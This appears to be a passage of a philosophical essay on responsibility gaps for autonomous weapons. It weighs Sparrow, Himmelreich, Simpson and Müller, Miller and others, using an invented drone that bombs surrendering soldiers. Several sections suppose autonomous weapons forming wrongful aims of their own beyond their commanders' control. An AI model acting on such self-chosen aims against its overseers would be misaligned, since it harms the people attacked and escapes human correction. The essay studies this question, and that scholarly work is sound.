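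So far the 1,000 patrols have been different ways a single patrol could go. But a general higher up the chain of command might order 1,000 real patrols. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of an unlawful strike, the chance that none of them carries one out is 0.98 to the power of 1,000, or about one in 600 million. Even with only 100 patrols, the chance of at least one unlawful strike is 87 percent.

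The general has about as much control over whether the drones strike somebody unlawfully as anyone has over anything in a war, but still doesn't control whether these particular soldiers die. This puts the general close to the killer in Random Killing, who knew that one of two people would die but not which. Himmelreich leaves collective decisions for later work, but his account seems to imply that whoever adopts such drones for a whole campaign is responsible for more than the officer who launches one of them is.

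### Answering for the risk

Himmelreich can reply that the commander should have to answer only for the risk, because the bombing itself was bad luck. The commander's only decision was to send out a drone that strikes unlawfully on one patrol in fifty. We can ask why the commander chose this region, whether a crewed aircraft would have been safer, and whether a smaller patrol area would have prevented some of the unlawful strikes. If the answers are bad, we can blame the commander for taking the risk.

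Sparrow's own view of artillery supports this reply. When a stray shell kills someone, he holds the officer responsible for "the decision to fire". Himmelreich likewise holds the drone's commander responsible for a decision that put people at risk. Sparrow can resist the parallel only by relying on his claim that a drone, unlike a shell, makes a decision of its own.

Apologies are harder to explain on this reply. Himmelreich says that answering for a decision may include apologising to the people it harmed. But if the commander has only a risk to answer for, it is hard to see why the soldiers' families should receive an apology that nobody else receives. The commander exposed everyone in the region to the same drone. The people below were also at risk on the 980 patrols without an unlawful strike, and no commander apologises to them.

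One way to repair the reply is to say that the deaths determine whom the commander must answer to, while the risk determines what the commander must answer for. The commander would then owe the families, but not other people in the region, a conversation about the decision to send the drone. This fits Himmelreich's view that two commanders who take the same risk are equally responsible, whatever their drones do. It also fits people's expectation that a careful driver who has hit a child should go to the parents, even if the driver can only explain how they were driving.

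### What believers in the gap mean by it

The reply may still miss what worries believers in the responsibility gap. Oimann argues that they use the term narrowly, to mean that no individual user of the weapon is morally responsible, after the event, for the outcome. Some critics answer that we can always hold responsible someone who risked the harm or contributed to it in a small way. Others point to the duties of engineers and organisations. Oimann replies that responsibility for designing, deploying and using a weapon can coexist, and that one does not replace another. A rifle's manufacturer is responsible for its safety, but the soldier is still responsible for firing it. If for some reason nobody could be responsible for the shot, the manufacturer's responsibility would not make up for that.

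Himmelreich is not one of the critics Oimann has in mind, and the objection affects him less than it affects them. His commander is an individual user who is morally responsible after the event, but for deploying the weapon rather than for the outcome. If Oimann is right, that does not fill a gap in responsibility for what the weapon then did.

Schieman's *The Soldier's Share* draws a similar distinction. Schieman grants that in one sense humans are obviously responsible for what lethal robots do if we let them loose, but thinks Sparrow is asking only about the share of responsibility that would have belonged to the soldier who made the final decision. Schieman doesn't think this share disappears. Soldiers fight for the ends of a political community and not just their own, so they have always shared responsibility with the people who command them, and a drone is one more tool in that arrangement.

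Himmelreich explains the commander's share of responsibility well, but he does not say what becomes of the soldier's share when a drone replaces the soldier. If a commander sends a human pilot on the patrol and the pilot bombs surrendering soldiers, the pilot is responsible for the bombing, and the commander is responsible for sending the pilot and taking the risk that the pilot would do such a thing. If the commander sends a drone instead, the commander's responsibility is the same, but there is no pilot to be responsible for the bombing.

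Wood (2024), replying to a paper by the philosopher Isaac Taylor, attributes more responsibility to deployment decisions than Himmelreich does. Wood argues that in almost all cases some human is "ultimately and obviously responsible for deployment decisions and everything following from those". If this is true, no share of responsibility is missing, because the commander is responsible for the bombing as well as the deployment. But the claim conflicts with the control condition, as does Wood's later description of users as authors of all outcomes.

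Sparrow has apparently never published a reply to Himmelreich, though he returned to the theme of his 2016 paper in an essay called *Robots and Respect Revisited*. Himmelreich grants that the commander is not responsible for the bombing, so Sparrow would only have had to explain why that matters, without defending much of his 2007 argument.

### Bridges, drugs and blameless deaths

It might not matter much if nobody is responsible for a particular death. People often die without anyone being to blame, and we do not usually conclude that somebody must have wronged them. Simpson and Müller think that some killings by robots will be like this, and they use the example of a bridge to explain why.

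An engineer has to build a bridge to a certain standard, an official has to inspect it, and drivers have to obey the posted limits. The standard might cover temperatures from −20 to 50°C, earthquakes of up to 5.0 on the Richter scale and vehicles of up to five tons. If a seven-ton truck brings the bridge down, the driver is responsible. If the bridge falls because there was too much sand in the concrete, the engineer is responsible, and probably the inspector as well. But if people die when the bridge collapses in a flood caused by rain that comes only once in 300 years, nobody is at fault, because the money needed to build a bridge strong enough to survive it could do more good elsewhere.

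Simpson and Müller call the required degree of reliability a *tolerance level*. It depends on what the system is good for, what greater safety would cost and who would suffer if the system failed. Once we know the tolerance level, we can say who is to blame for a failure. It may be someone who built, approved or used the system badly. If everyone did what was required and the system still failed, nobody is to blame, because we cannot blame people for not doing more than they had to.

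With some products, a single failure doesn't show whether they are reliable enough. Simpson and Müller mention mefloquine, a malaria drug that makes some patients hallucinate. If the acceptable rate is one patient in 1,000, we can't judge from one man's hallucinations whether the drug meets the standard, so we have to count cases across many patients. If the drug does meet it, the company that sells it is not to blame for his hallucinations, but Simpson and Müller think it is responsible for them and may owe him compensation. This distinction allows that Himmelreich's commander may have to answer for a bombing without being to blame for it.

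As with the drug, nobody could tell from the bombing of the surrendering soldiers alone whether the drone was reliable enough, but the record of all 1,000 patrols would be good evidence.

The dead soldiers had a right that the drone not attack them. Simpson and Müller use Judith Thomson's distinction between infringing a right and violating it to explain how a death can go against someone's right without anyone having acted wrongly. Someone who turns a runaway trolley away from five workers and towards one infringes that worker's right not to be killed, but does not violate it if turning the trolley was permissible. Similarly, they say, it could be permissible to use robots that attack one non-combatant for every hundred combatants. The robots would infringe the non-combatants' rights, but nobody would be to blame for their deaths. The invented drone has a worse record than these robots,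 with one unlawful strike for every 45 lawful ones.

### How much risk an army may impose

Whether the bombing was blameless in this sense depends on what the tolerance level should be. Civilians did not agree to be near killer robots. An army that sends robots in place of its soldiers seems to protect them by shifting the danger to civilians on the other side. One could argue that the tolerance level must therefore be strict, so that someone is to blame for every civilian a robot kills.

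Simpson and Müller take this objection seriously, and illustrate it with an example from the philosopher James Lenman. Twenty million people each face a one in 500,000 risk of death, so we should expect 40 of them to die. One policy halves everyone's risk, which reduces the expected deaths to 20. Another reduces them to 11, but raises the risk for one million people to one in 100,000, five times what it was. The second policy saves more lives, but it is objectionable because it makes those million people less safe for the sake of everybody else.

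Simpson and Müller reply that robots need not be like this, because the civilians were already in danger. They argue that the fair comparison is with the danger from an all-human army. If robots put civilians in less danger than human soldiers would, both sides gain, even if the army that owns the robots gains more. Simpson and Müller therefore set two conditions. The risk to civilians from a force with robots must be lower than the risk from an all-human force, and as low as the technology allows.

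We can apply these conditions to the invented drone if we count surrendering soldiers with the civilians. The drone made 20 unlawful strikes. If human pilots on the same patrols would have made 30, the drone meets the first condition, but it fails the second if a feasible change to its camera would have reduced its unlawful strikes to ten. If human pilots would have made only ten, the drone should not have flown. A commander therefore needs figures like these to show that nobody was to blame for the soldiers' deaths, and Himmelreich's commander would also need them to justify taking the risk.

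### Whether a robot's choice is like the weather

Sparrow would reject the comparison with the bridge, because rain, unlike an autonomous weapon, does not decide anything. Simpson and Müller partly agree, since they apply their account of blameless malfunctions only to machines with limited autonomy, whose ends the programmers have fixed. They argue that whoever sends out a machine that comes closer to choosing its own ends is responsible for what it does.

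Simpson and Müller reach this conclusion by disputing Sparrow's view of child soldiers. The Lord's Resistance Army, a rebel group that began in Uganda, abducted children and made them fight. Simpson and Müller think it obvious that its leader, Joseph Kony, and the adults who helped him are responsible for the deaths of the people these children killed. Kony's evil aims are part of the reason, but it is also negligent to give anyone the tools for a dangerous task if they lack the competence to use them, even when the task is permissible. An adult who gives a learner driver the car keys and stays at home is responsible if the learner crashes. They think the same is true of a commander who sends out a nearly autonomous robot.

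The two parts of their argument do not fit together well. Sending a robot out is negligent only if the robot is not good enough for the task, and their tolerance level is supposed to settle how good it has to be. A nearly autonomous drone might make 20 unlawful strikes where human pilots would have made 30, when nobody could build a better one. Their standard then permits using the drone, so the commander who sends it out is not negligent. But they also say that their account of blameless malfunctions does not apply to such machines. The most reliable nearly autonomous weapons are therefore the ones that leave Sparrow's gap open.

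They could close it by treating the robot's choices as one more source of risk. People often think about animals this way. Sebastian Köhler, whose argument Oimann summarises, compares machines with police dogs and racehorses. If a handler has taken every precaution and the dog still bites a passer-by, Köhler thinks nobody is responsible and we should call the bite an accident, not a responsibility gap. The comparison with a dog is a better reply to Sparrow than the comparison with a rainstorm, because a dog has something like ends of its own, yet few people think using police dogs is wrong in itself.

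Police dogs, however, bite people only occasionally, and their handlers are usually close enough to call them off. Many people would object to sending a pack of dogs into a region to find and kill enemy soldiers, even if the dogs made fewer mistakes than infantry, and they might well use Sparrow's language about treating the enemy like vermin.

### Control gaps

The accounts disagree about how many of the 1,000 patrols end in a responsibility gap. By Himmelreich's definition the number could be 920, because he thinks nobody is responsible for any particular strike, whereas a human pilot would have to answer even for the lawful ones. For Simpson and Müller, at most the 20 unlawful strikes cause deaths for which nobody is to blame. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023), in *The risks of autonomous machines*, think there are no responsibility gaps, because either the harm is blameless or we can indirectly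 blame someone, such as a designer, manufacturer or regulator.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, argue that the very idea of a responsibility gap is incoherent. They define a gap as a case in which blame is fitting for what a machine did, although we cannot blame any human for it. They then reason as follows:

1. If blame is fitting, there is a reason to blame someone.
2. If there is a reason to do something, it is possible to do it.
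3. So if blame is fitting, it is possible to blame someone.

If this is right, nothing could satisfy both halves of their definition. One might dispute the second step, but Sparrow does not have to. His premise is only that it is wrong to use weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, which is coherent even if blame would not be fitting after a drone has bombed surrendering soldiers.

Himmelreich's definition avoids the contradiction too, because it requires only that a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks object that a minimal agent is better compared with a young child than with an adult, and that we see no problem with young children not being to blame for what they do. But Sparrow has already compared autonomous weapons with children and reached the opposite conclusion. Even if we don't mind that a small child who fires a gun escapes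 blame, it does not follow that an army may send children to war as long as they shoot accurately.

Their positive proposal is more useful than their argument from incoherence. They think the real problem is a control gap, which exists when a machine's actual control falls short of the moral control it should have or imitate. In practice, such a machine exposes other people to an unacceptable risk. They compare a drunk driver with a sober one who has an accident because the sun is in her eyes. The drunk driver had too little control from the moment he got into the car, whether or not he reached home safely. The sober driver had enough, so the harm she does is an accident, however terrible.

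Whether the invented drone has a control gap depends on whether 20 unlawful strikes in 1,000 patrols is an acceptable rate for a machine of that type. If it is not, the drone had a control gap on every patrol, including the 80 on which it never fired. If it is, the drone had none, even on the patrol that killed the surrendering soldiers. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks don't think it is enough for a machine to make fewer mistakes than people. We forgive some flaws in people because they are part of being human, but we may have no reason to forgive similar flaws in a machine.

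They think a duty to prevent control gaps falls on designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators, but they barely mention the person who sends the machine out. That is a serious omission in war, because the risk depends so much on the mission. They suggest keeping drones away from built-up areas to reduce the control a machine needs. A commander who moved the patrol from farmland to empty desert might prevent most of the unlawful strikes without any change to the software. So the same drone can have a control gap on one mission and not on another, and the commander should share the duty to close it.

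If the drone was safe enough and the commander used it well, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would call the soldiers' deaths an accident. Himmelreich would still expect the commander to answer for the risk. Both views can be right, since Veluwenkamp and Hindriks are concerned with blame and Himmelreich mostly with answerability. The families would then receive an explanation and perhaps an apology, but would have nobody to blame.

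In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be*, Veluwenkamp (2025) argues that the concept of a responsibility gap is defective and should be split in two. An *epistemic responsibility gap* is a difficulty in finding out who is to blame. For example, an inquiry into the bombing might be unable to tell whether the soldiers died because the classifier was badly trained or because the commander entered the wrong patrol area. A *control misalignment* occurs when control is not distributed as it should be. Veluwenkamp recommends the new concepts because they better guide the people who develop and oversee such machines.

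They probably do, since an army can improve its records or change who supervises a drone, but it is less clear what it could do about a responsibility gap in the old sense. Neither concept seems to cover the case that worried Sparrow, though. In that case the inquiry establishes every fact, the drone was as safe as it should have been, the right people had control, and still no human decided that these soldiers should die. The case may not need a name if the drone's decision was only one way an acceptable risk can turn out badly, but Sparrow thinks the decision was more than that.

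## Whether a weapon's own choice of target breaks the commander's control

Suppose an officer plans to attack an enemy post next to farmland. The officer can shell the post, send a drone that chooses its own targets, send an adult soldier or, as some rebel commanders do, send a child with a gun. Each method kills farmers by mistake on 20 missions in 1,000, the officer knows this, and today's mission is one of the 20.

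Robust tracking control gives the same result in all four cases, while Sparrow's account gives three different results. Under robust tracking control, the officer does not control whether these farmers die, because most missions kill no farmers, but does control whether they face a 2 percent risk of dying.

| What the officer sends | Operational control: who is responsible for the farmers' deaths | Robust tracking control: what the officer controls |
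|---|---|---|
| Shells | The officer | The risk |
| A drone that really chooses its own targets | Nobody | The risk |
| An adult soldier | The soldier | The risk |
| A child soldier | Nobody | The risk |

The equal error rates are artificial. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* warns against comparing a machine's reliability directly with a person's, because reliability depends on who uses a system and where. The same drone may make few mistakes when a careful officer uses it over desert and many when a careless one uses it over farmland. The 2 percent must therefore be the error rate of the whole arrangement, including the officer's choice of mission. Assuming equal rates is still useful, because the error rate then cannot explain any difference in how we judge the four cases.

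Himmelreich thinks nobody is responsible for the deaths of these particular farmers, whether a drone or a shell killed them, since the officer controlled only the risk. But he speaks of a responsibility gap only in the drone's case, because a gap requires a minimal agent to have done the harm, and a shell is not an agent. So the weapon's choice matters to whether he sees the lack of a responsible person as a problem, but not to what he thinks the commander controls.

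### What a choice adds to an error

A weapon that chooses its own targets could make a different pattern of mistakes. Shells that miss land more or less at random around the point the gunners aimed at, while a drone's mistakes depend on what its software responds to. In his 2016 paper, Sparrow points out that a drone targeting armed men would have to distinguish someone with an assault rifle from someone with a metal tube or a folded umbrella. If it can't, a farmer carrying a length of pipe is in danger from every drone with the same software, wherever he walks. But a pattern like this gives the officer more control, because an officer who learns of it can ground the drones on days when farmers are laying pipes.

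Sparrow says an autonomous weapon *could* attack the wrong target. If "could" refers to probability, the four cases are the same, since the probability is 2 percent in each. He must mean something more like a person's freedom to do otherwise. The adult soldier has that freedom, and perhaps the child does, but it is hard to see how a drone would get it from software that matches shapes against a library.

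Sparrow's remaining claim, about authorship, is that an agent's own decision belongs to the agent and not to whoever gave the order. An adult soldier's decision to shoot does seem to change what the officer has to answer for, and there are two ways to explain this. Perhaps any agent's choice cuts the connection between the order and the death. Or perhaps responsibility passes from the officer to the soldier, which can happen only because the soldier is able to bear it. On the second explanation, the drone's choice does not excuse the officer, because the drone cannot bear responsibility. Sparrow therefore needs the first explanation to be true.

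We can test this by changing Himmelreich's mountain rescue. Suppose a ranger deliberately cuts the climber's rope to settle an old quarrel. Most people would hold the ranger responsible for the death, and would blame the rescue commander only if there had been some warning. Now suppose the commander sends a rescue dog, and it chews through the rope. The dog had something like ends of its own, but people would still ask the commander why it was near the rope. The ranger's choice largely excuses the commander and the dog's does not, which suggests that a choice excuses the person in charge only if whoever made it can be responsible.

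Criminal law treats adults who use small children to commit crimes similarly. An adult who sends a five-year-old to take a purse is guilty of the theft, even though the child took it. The parallel is imperfect because that adult wanted the purse, while our officer did not want the farmers dead.

Child soldiers are Sparrow's main evidence that a choice can excuse the commander even when the chooser is not responsible. They make a poor test case because sending children to fight is a serious wrong against the children. Anyone who considers the example will blame the officer for that, which makes it hard to tell whether they also blame the officer for the farmers' deaths. Simpson and Müller attribute the adults' responsibility to negligence, but that explanation does not apply here because this child makes no more mistakes than the adult.

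Himmelreich does not really argue for his answer either. His definition has no clause about what happens between the order and the outcome, so it treats the four cases alike. His supporting examples don't test the point, because in Random Killing the machine picks a victim without having any aims, and in Failed Rescue nobody on the mountain chooses to do harm. The dog case supports his view about drones, but the ranger case suggests that his definition leaves out something that matters when the subordinate is an adult.

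### Robillard's dilemma

Michael Robillard thinks there is no room for a weapon that chooses but cannot be responsible. Robillard's *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) calls it incoherent to say that a weapon makes genuine decisions without being morally responsible for them. He sets out the reasoning in a short essay, *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* (2017). Either the weapon is an agent in the morally relevant sense or it isn't:

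- If it is not an agent, responsibility falls on the people who contributed to the harm, to the extent that they knew or should have known about it and could have acted differently. If no rational person could have foreseen the harm, it was an accident like any other equipment failure, and the lack of a responsible person is not a moral problem.
- If it is an agent, it is responsible in direct proportion to its autonomy. It may also have rights or interests, in which case we could seriously wrong it by reprogramming it or making it fight our wars.

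Robillard thinks that autonomous weapons are probably not agents, though he admits he could be wrong. He suggests that we judge them as we judge institutions. He says it makes no moral difference whether software or an office full of workers carries out a set of decision procedures. The system may do something that no one intended, but this is common in collective projects.

The office building contains people, though. If they approve an attack on farmers because an analyst misread a photograph, someone can ask the analyst to explain. If software makes the same error, engineers may have chosen its training images, but none of them ever looked at these farmers.

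The dilemma also depends on what counts as an agent. Robillard means something that can guide itself by moral and other reasons, be responsible, and have rights or interests. Healthy adults have all three features, but children have rights and make decisions long before we hold them fully responsible. So we can coherently suppose that something has one of these features without the others. His phrase "in direct proportion" also implies that autonomy comes in degrees, which is odd in an argument that a weapon either is an agent or is not.

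It may be more useful to read Robillard as making a claim about shares of responsibility. Let *C* be the humans' share of responsibility for a death and *M* the machine's, as fractions of what one adult would bear for deciding on the same killing. Robillard holds that, accidents aside, *C* + *M* = 1, so as a weapon becomes more autonomous, it gains whatever responsibility the humans lose. Sparrow thinks that *C* shrinks to little or nothing while *M* is still zero, so over some range of autonomy *C* + *M* is well below 1. Neither argues for his view of how the shares change.

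Everyday judgements about children give Sparrow some support. If a ten-year-old throws a stone that blinds a classmate, we blame the child less than we would blame an adult. If the parents supervised the child properly, we do not pass the rest of the blame to them, so nobody bears it. But our officer sent the drone out to kill people, whereas those parents did not send the child out to throw stones.

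Robillard also fears that belief in a responsibility gap will discourage designers and commanders from examining their own part in a harm. He may be right, but that effect would not make the belief false.

Robillard's argument threatens Himmelreich's account less than it seems to. Himmelreich calls weapons minimal agents that decide without being responsible, but he uses "decide" in a weak sense. One reason he gives for attributing beliefs and intentions to computers is that it may be an efficient way to describe them. A drone that decides only in this sense is not an agent in Robillard's sense, so the people around it are responsible for what it does.

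### Whether the officer's intention gets through

By 2016, Sparrow was less sure of his argument about responsibility and was asking whether killing by robot shows respect for the enemy. He took from the philosopher Thomas Nagel the idea that attackers must maintain an "interpersonal" relationship with the people they attack, even in war. Sparrow rejects the argument that officers who launch autonomous weapons cannot do this because they do not know whom the weapons will kill. An officer who fires a cruise missile at coordinates 1,000 km away is unlikely to know who is there. Someone who lays a mine cannot know whom it will kill, because nothing has settled that yet. If these people can have the right relationship to their victims, it is not clear why a drone's commander could not.

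This concession means that an order can leave open who will die without breaking the connection between the officer and the dead.

He suggests that the weapon's agency might break it instead. A machine that is not a full moral agent might still be an "artificial agent" with enough agency, "or a simulacrum of such", to disturb the transmission of the officer's intention. He adds that this argument has been controversial, and he suspects it needs a more demanding idea of autonomy than the one in his 2016 paper. Some of the weapons then being designed seemed likely to have no agency at all, and he says these would arguably transmit their users' intentions.

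If a drone only seems to have intentions of its own, that should not be enough to interrupt the officer's. A similar problem arises for Sparrow's idea that the troubling weapons are those whose behaviour we struggle to explain without attributing reasons to them, because how much we struggle depends partly on how well we understand the software. If engineers found a simpler way to explain why a drone attacked, its commander would become responsible for the attack, even though nothing about the drone or the order had changed.

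The two surrender cases also differ in whether the weapon transmits the commander's intention. Sparrow's aircraft interrupts that intention by substituting an aim of its own, whereas Himmelreich's drone keeps the aim its commander gave it and merely misidentifies people. The remark about transmission therefore gives no reason to excuse the drone's commander.

Others doubt that autonomous weapons differ in this way from ordinary ones. In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), Ryan Jenkins and Duncan Purves call the distinction illusory when it comes to respect for the enemy. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2018), Leveringhaus argues that such robots are best seen as carrying out targeting decisions that their programmers have made. If that is right, an intention does reach the target, but it is the programmers', so it does not follow that the commander is responsible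 for the result.

### Programmers and learning

Sparrow excused the programmers because a weapon that learns may do things they could neither control nor predict. Swoboda (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, replies that the programmer still controls when and how the weapon learns from experience, and can predict its "non-local behaviour", presumably what it tends to do overall rather than on one occasion. Someone who writes a strong chess program cannot predict its 30th move but knows that it will play to win. Swoboda thinks this is enough to hold the programmer responsible.

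Control over learning is a good answer to Sparrow's comparison between programmers and parents. An army can stop a drone from learning, test it for a year and make 1,000 copies, which parents cannot do with an eighteen-year-old. If the programmers switch off learning before launch, the drone that flies is the same as the one they tested. If the drone kept learning, its error rate might rise from 2 percent in January to 10 percent by June, and its commander could then infer very little from the January figure.

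But switching off learning does not restore operational control, because the drone still selects its targets and no human has selected these farmers. Swoboda's programmer can predict the drone's tendency to kill the wrong people at a certain rate, which is the same sort of thing Himmelreich's commander controls. So the reply makes it easier to hold programmers responsible for a dangerous weapon, but not for a particular death.

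### What a commander can foresee

A commander who controls a risk is still not responsible for it if they could not have known about it. Himmelreich cites John Danaher and a 2013 chapter on lethal robots by Heather Roff for the view that commanders lack the necessary foresight. He replies that any commander can foresee targeting mistakes. He intends this reply to cover wrongful aims too, because his reasons for thinking that failures are foreseeable do not depend on how or why a mission goes wrong.

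Roff and Himmelreich may be talking about different things. If Roff means that nobody can foresee which people a drone will wrongly kill, and Himmelreich means that anyone can foresee that it may wrongly kill someone, both are right.

Such general foresight is easy to have, though. Any officer who sends out a platoon can foresee that one of its members might murder a prisoner, but we do not hold the officer responsible for a murder on that ground alone. We ask whether there was a particular reason to expect it, such as an earlier threat.

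The tests that armies run on new weapons give Himmelreich better evidence. A drone that attacks the wrong people on 2 percent of missions will do so about 20 times in 1,000 realistic trials, and a commander who has read the results knows roughly what to expect. Tests reveal much less about rare events. If a drone forms a wrongful aim once in 10,000 missions, the chance that it never appears in 1,000 independent trials is 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 90 percent. Some aims might never appear in a test, such as a robot's desire to avenge other robots, which could arise only after some had been lost. So the reply works well for mistaken beliefs but much less well for wrongful aims, which are Sparrow's concern.

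In *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the philosopher Seumas Miller (2025) argues that commanders can be responsible even for some harm they could not predict, because knowing that a weapon is unpredictable is itself relevant knowledge. If politicians and commanders knew, or should have known, that a weapon's effects were unpredictable and might include many deaths, they are responsible for the unjust harm that follows from deploying it. Miller appeals to the precautionary principle, which calls for restraint when we know too little about what a dangerous technology will do. On this view, a commander who cannot say how a weapon will behave has a reason not to deploy it.

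Miller accepts that unpredictability reduces a commander's control but denies that it always eliminates that control. How much control remains depends on things like whether the weapon can go on learning during a mission, how large its explosive charge is, how far it can travel and how close civilians are. If a short-range drone with a small charge is flying over trenches in an area that civilians left long ago, it can act unexpectedly with little danger of killing the wrong people.

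Miller also gives a reason to doubt that these weapons have ends in the sense Sparrow needs. Sparrow writes of internal states that "function as ends", but Miller compares robots' internal states with those of the human immune system. An immune system detects things, attacks some of them and sometimes attacks the wrong ones, but nobody thinks it decides anything in a way that could relieve a person of responsibility. Miller argues that robots cannot respond to moral principles as such, only to substitutes that humans have chosen or the robot has learned. One substitute might be a rule to shoot at armed bipeds in light-blue uniforms that are not close to other bipeds. Learning can improve the substitute without giving the robot any understanding of why it should spare civilians.

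But Miller also says that a robot can be a "controlling agent", and that nothing counts as one if another controlling agent has complete or nearly complete control over it. Sparrow could use this to argue that a commander's control over a weapon that is a controlling agent must be seriously incomplete. Miller answers that control comes in degrees and that the commander may still have enough. He lists what affects the degree of control, but neither he nor Sparrow says how much is enough.

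### Sharing responsibility for the outcome

In Miller's main example, a soldier on the ground reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb. Members of a drone crew confirm this from close-up video, their commander gives the order, and an operator fires. Miller holds each of them individually responsible for their own contribution and jointly responsible for the man's death. This goes further than Himmelreich, who holds the commander responsible only for the risk.

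The theory is harder to apply when a strike kills the wrong people. Miller defines a joint action as one whose participants share an end that each has only because the others have it too. In a simpler version of the example, with one analyst and one operator, they share the end of killing the man if and only if they know that he is laying a bomb. If he was digging a ditch, his death was not what they were jointly trying to achieve. They may still be responsible, but because they should have foreseen the danger rather than because of their shared end. If software replaces the analyst, one fewer person shares the responsibility, since Miller thinks that a machine cannot share an end with anyone in this sense.

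He suggests that armies can close some gaps by redesigning military roles. An officer who accepts a duty to watch a weapon and stop bad attacks is responsible for failing to do so. This answers Sparrow's complaint about unfair punishment only if the officer has the time and information to do the job. Miller discusses a weapon that a human could physically override, but not quickly enough to make an informed judgement. The commanders who jointly decided to use it are then responsible for its attacks. He would prohibit weapons that no human can override once they are active, although he does not think they leave a gap in moral responsibility.

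### What the law requires of a military superior

International criminal law is less sweeping than the army regulation that Himmelreich quotes when he compares autonomous weapons with soldiers. It has a doctrine called superior responsibility, or command responsibility, under which superiors can be guilty because of crimes that their subordinates commit. Spadaro (2023), in *A Weapon is No Subordinate*, describes its three basic elements:

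1. The accused and the person who committed the crime were superior and subordinate, which requires that the superior had effective control.
2. The superior knew about the crime, or should have known. The exact standard varies between courts, and between military and civilian superiors.
3. The superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it.

Effective control means the material ability to prevent or repress crimes, or to refer them to the authorities. Robust tracking control depends on what follows from an order, but a superior has effective control if they could have stopped or punished a crime even though nobody ordered it.

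Some lawyers think that an officer can have effective control over an autonomous weapon because, as with soldiers, the officer decides where it goes, what it may attack and when it returns. Spadaro replies that officers make the same decisions about every weapon, and nobody concludes that a rifle is a subordinate. The International Criminal Court's list of signs of effective control also includes the power to promote and discipline people, and whether the superior represents the ideology that the subordinates follow, which make little sense for a machine.

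Spadaro's main point is that an officer controls soldiers through what they understand. Training assumes that soldiers have common sense and a basic morality, and the threat of punishment can deter those whom training does not reach. Suppose a patrol and a drone both lose contact with headquarters. The soldiers still remember their training and know they may face a court martial, so the officer keeps some influence over them. The officer's only remaining control over the drone is the limits set before launch. An officer who delegates authority to a soldier also passes on some responsibility and acquires a duty to oversee the soldier. An officer cannot delegate to a weapon in this way, because it cannot take on the responsibility. Spadaro cites a study in which staff at the Dutch Ministry of Defence attributed more agency to an autonomous weapon than to a drone with a human operator, but she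 denies that this makes the weapon legally a soldier.

The doctrine also requires that a subordinate whom a court could punish has committed a complete crime, including its mental element. A machine cannot have the required mental state. For the same reason, Bo writes in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* about crimes committed "with and not by" autonomous weapons.

This requirement would be a problem for Himmelreich's comparison even if the drone were human. A soldier who honestly mistook surrendering troops for a legitimate target would probably lack the intent that the war crime requires. The subordinate would then have committed no crime, so the commander could not be guilty as a superior. Superior responsibility fits Sparrow's case better because the killing there is deliberate, but the killer is a machine that no court could punish.

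Lawyers also disagree about what a superior is guilty of. According to Spadaro, most scholars and judges think that superiors are responsible for their subordinates' crimes, while others think they are guilty of a separate offence, neglecting their duty. Critics of the doctrine object that it convicts people of grave crimes when they only failed to act, much as Sparrow objects to punishing officers for what their weapons decide. Himmelreich's commander is responsible for taking a risk but not for the bombing, which makes him closer to someone who has neglected a duty. So on the majority view, the law holds some commanders responsible for more than Himmelreich does.

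Oimann's objection to replacing one person's responsibility with another's also applies here. When a court convicts a superior under the doctrine of command responsibility, the soldier who did the killing remains guilty. Because the doctrine adds a second culprit to a crime that already has one, it is a poor model for a case that may have no culprit.

None of this weakens Himmelreich's argument much, because he compares weapons with soldiers only in terms of intentional agency. If Spadaro is right, the officer is the user of a dangerous weapon, as in the artillery case, where even Sparrow holds the officer responsible. But Sparrow expected the law to treat such machines as tools whether or not that was accurate, so he would not accept a legal classification as proof that a drone's choices belong to its commander.

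Spadaro still finds the doctrine useful for working out what superiors must do to prevent war crimes when their forces use autonomous weapons. The people who configure and launch the drones are subordinates in the full sense, so an officer who learns that they are about to deliberately send drones against a village has a duty to stop them.

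## Whether a commander can be responsible without control

Sparrow and Himmelreich disagree about how much control a commander has, but neither questions the control condition. If people can be responsible for things they do not control, the commander might be responsible for the deaths of the surrendering soldiers even though the drone selected them as targets. Sparrow's argument would then lose its second premise, and Himmelreich would not need to deny that the commander is responsible for the bombing.

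In *Responsibility beyond Control*, van de Poel and Sand (2023) defend the claim that people are blameworthy only for things within their control. Philosophers often state the control condition more broadly, saying that others can morally assess us only for what depends on factors we control. Van de Poel and Sand argue that this version is too broad because control matters little to some kinds of moral assessment. They then ask what other kinds of responsibility require.

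### Owing an explanation, owing repair and deserving blame

If someone slaps a friend during a conversation, van de Poel and Sand think the friend can fairly ask why, even if it turns out that a seizure moved the arm. Demanding an explanation requires only a reasonable suspicion that the other person had control. If the slap caused an injury, the person who had the seizure should also call a doctor. Nobody could blame them for the slap, but helping requires only that they have control over what they do now.

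After the bombing, the commander should likewise send medics to any survivors, whoever is to blame. The families can also demand an explanation of the bombing itself, but only while they reasonably suspect that the commander controlled it. That suspicion ends once the commander shows that the drone chose the target. If everyone already knows that the weapon chooses its own targets, the families may have had little reason to suspect the commander in the first place.

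Van de Poel and Sand base their account of blame on Fischer and Ravizza's guidance control, which is easier to have over a particular consequence than Himmelreich's kind of control. A person has guidance control over a consequence if they have guidance control over some act and we can reasonably expect them to believe that the consequence will or may result from it. The commander had guidance control over the decision to send the drone and should have believed that it might bomb people who had surrendered. So the commander arguably had guidance control over the bombing, unless it matters that the commander had never heard of these particular soldiers.

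This condition seems too easy to meet. Someone who buys a lottery ticket guides the purchase and reasonably believes that the ticket may win, but does not control whether it does. The words "or may" turn a condition about control into one about foresight. Perhaps foresight is enough for responsibility, but then it would be clearer to say that responsibility for an outcome does not always require control over it.

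### Luck in how things turn out

On Himmelreich's account, two commanders who make the same checks and take the same risk are equally responsible, even if only one of their drones bombs surrendering soldiers. Believers in resultant moral luck say one commander is responsible for deaths and the other is not, although the difference between them is only luck. The philosopher Thomas Nagel made the problem famous. We accept the control condition in the abstract, yet we judge people more harshly when things turn out badly.

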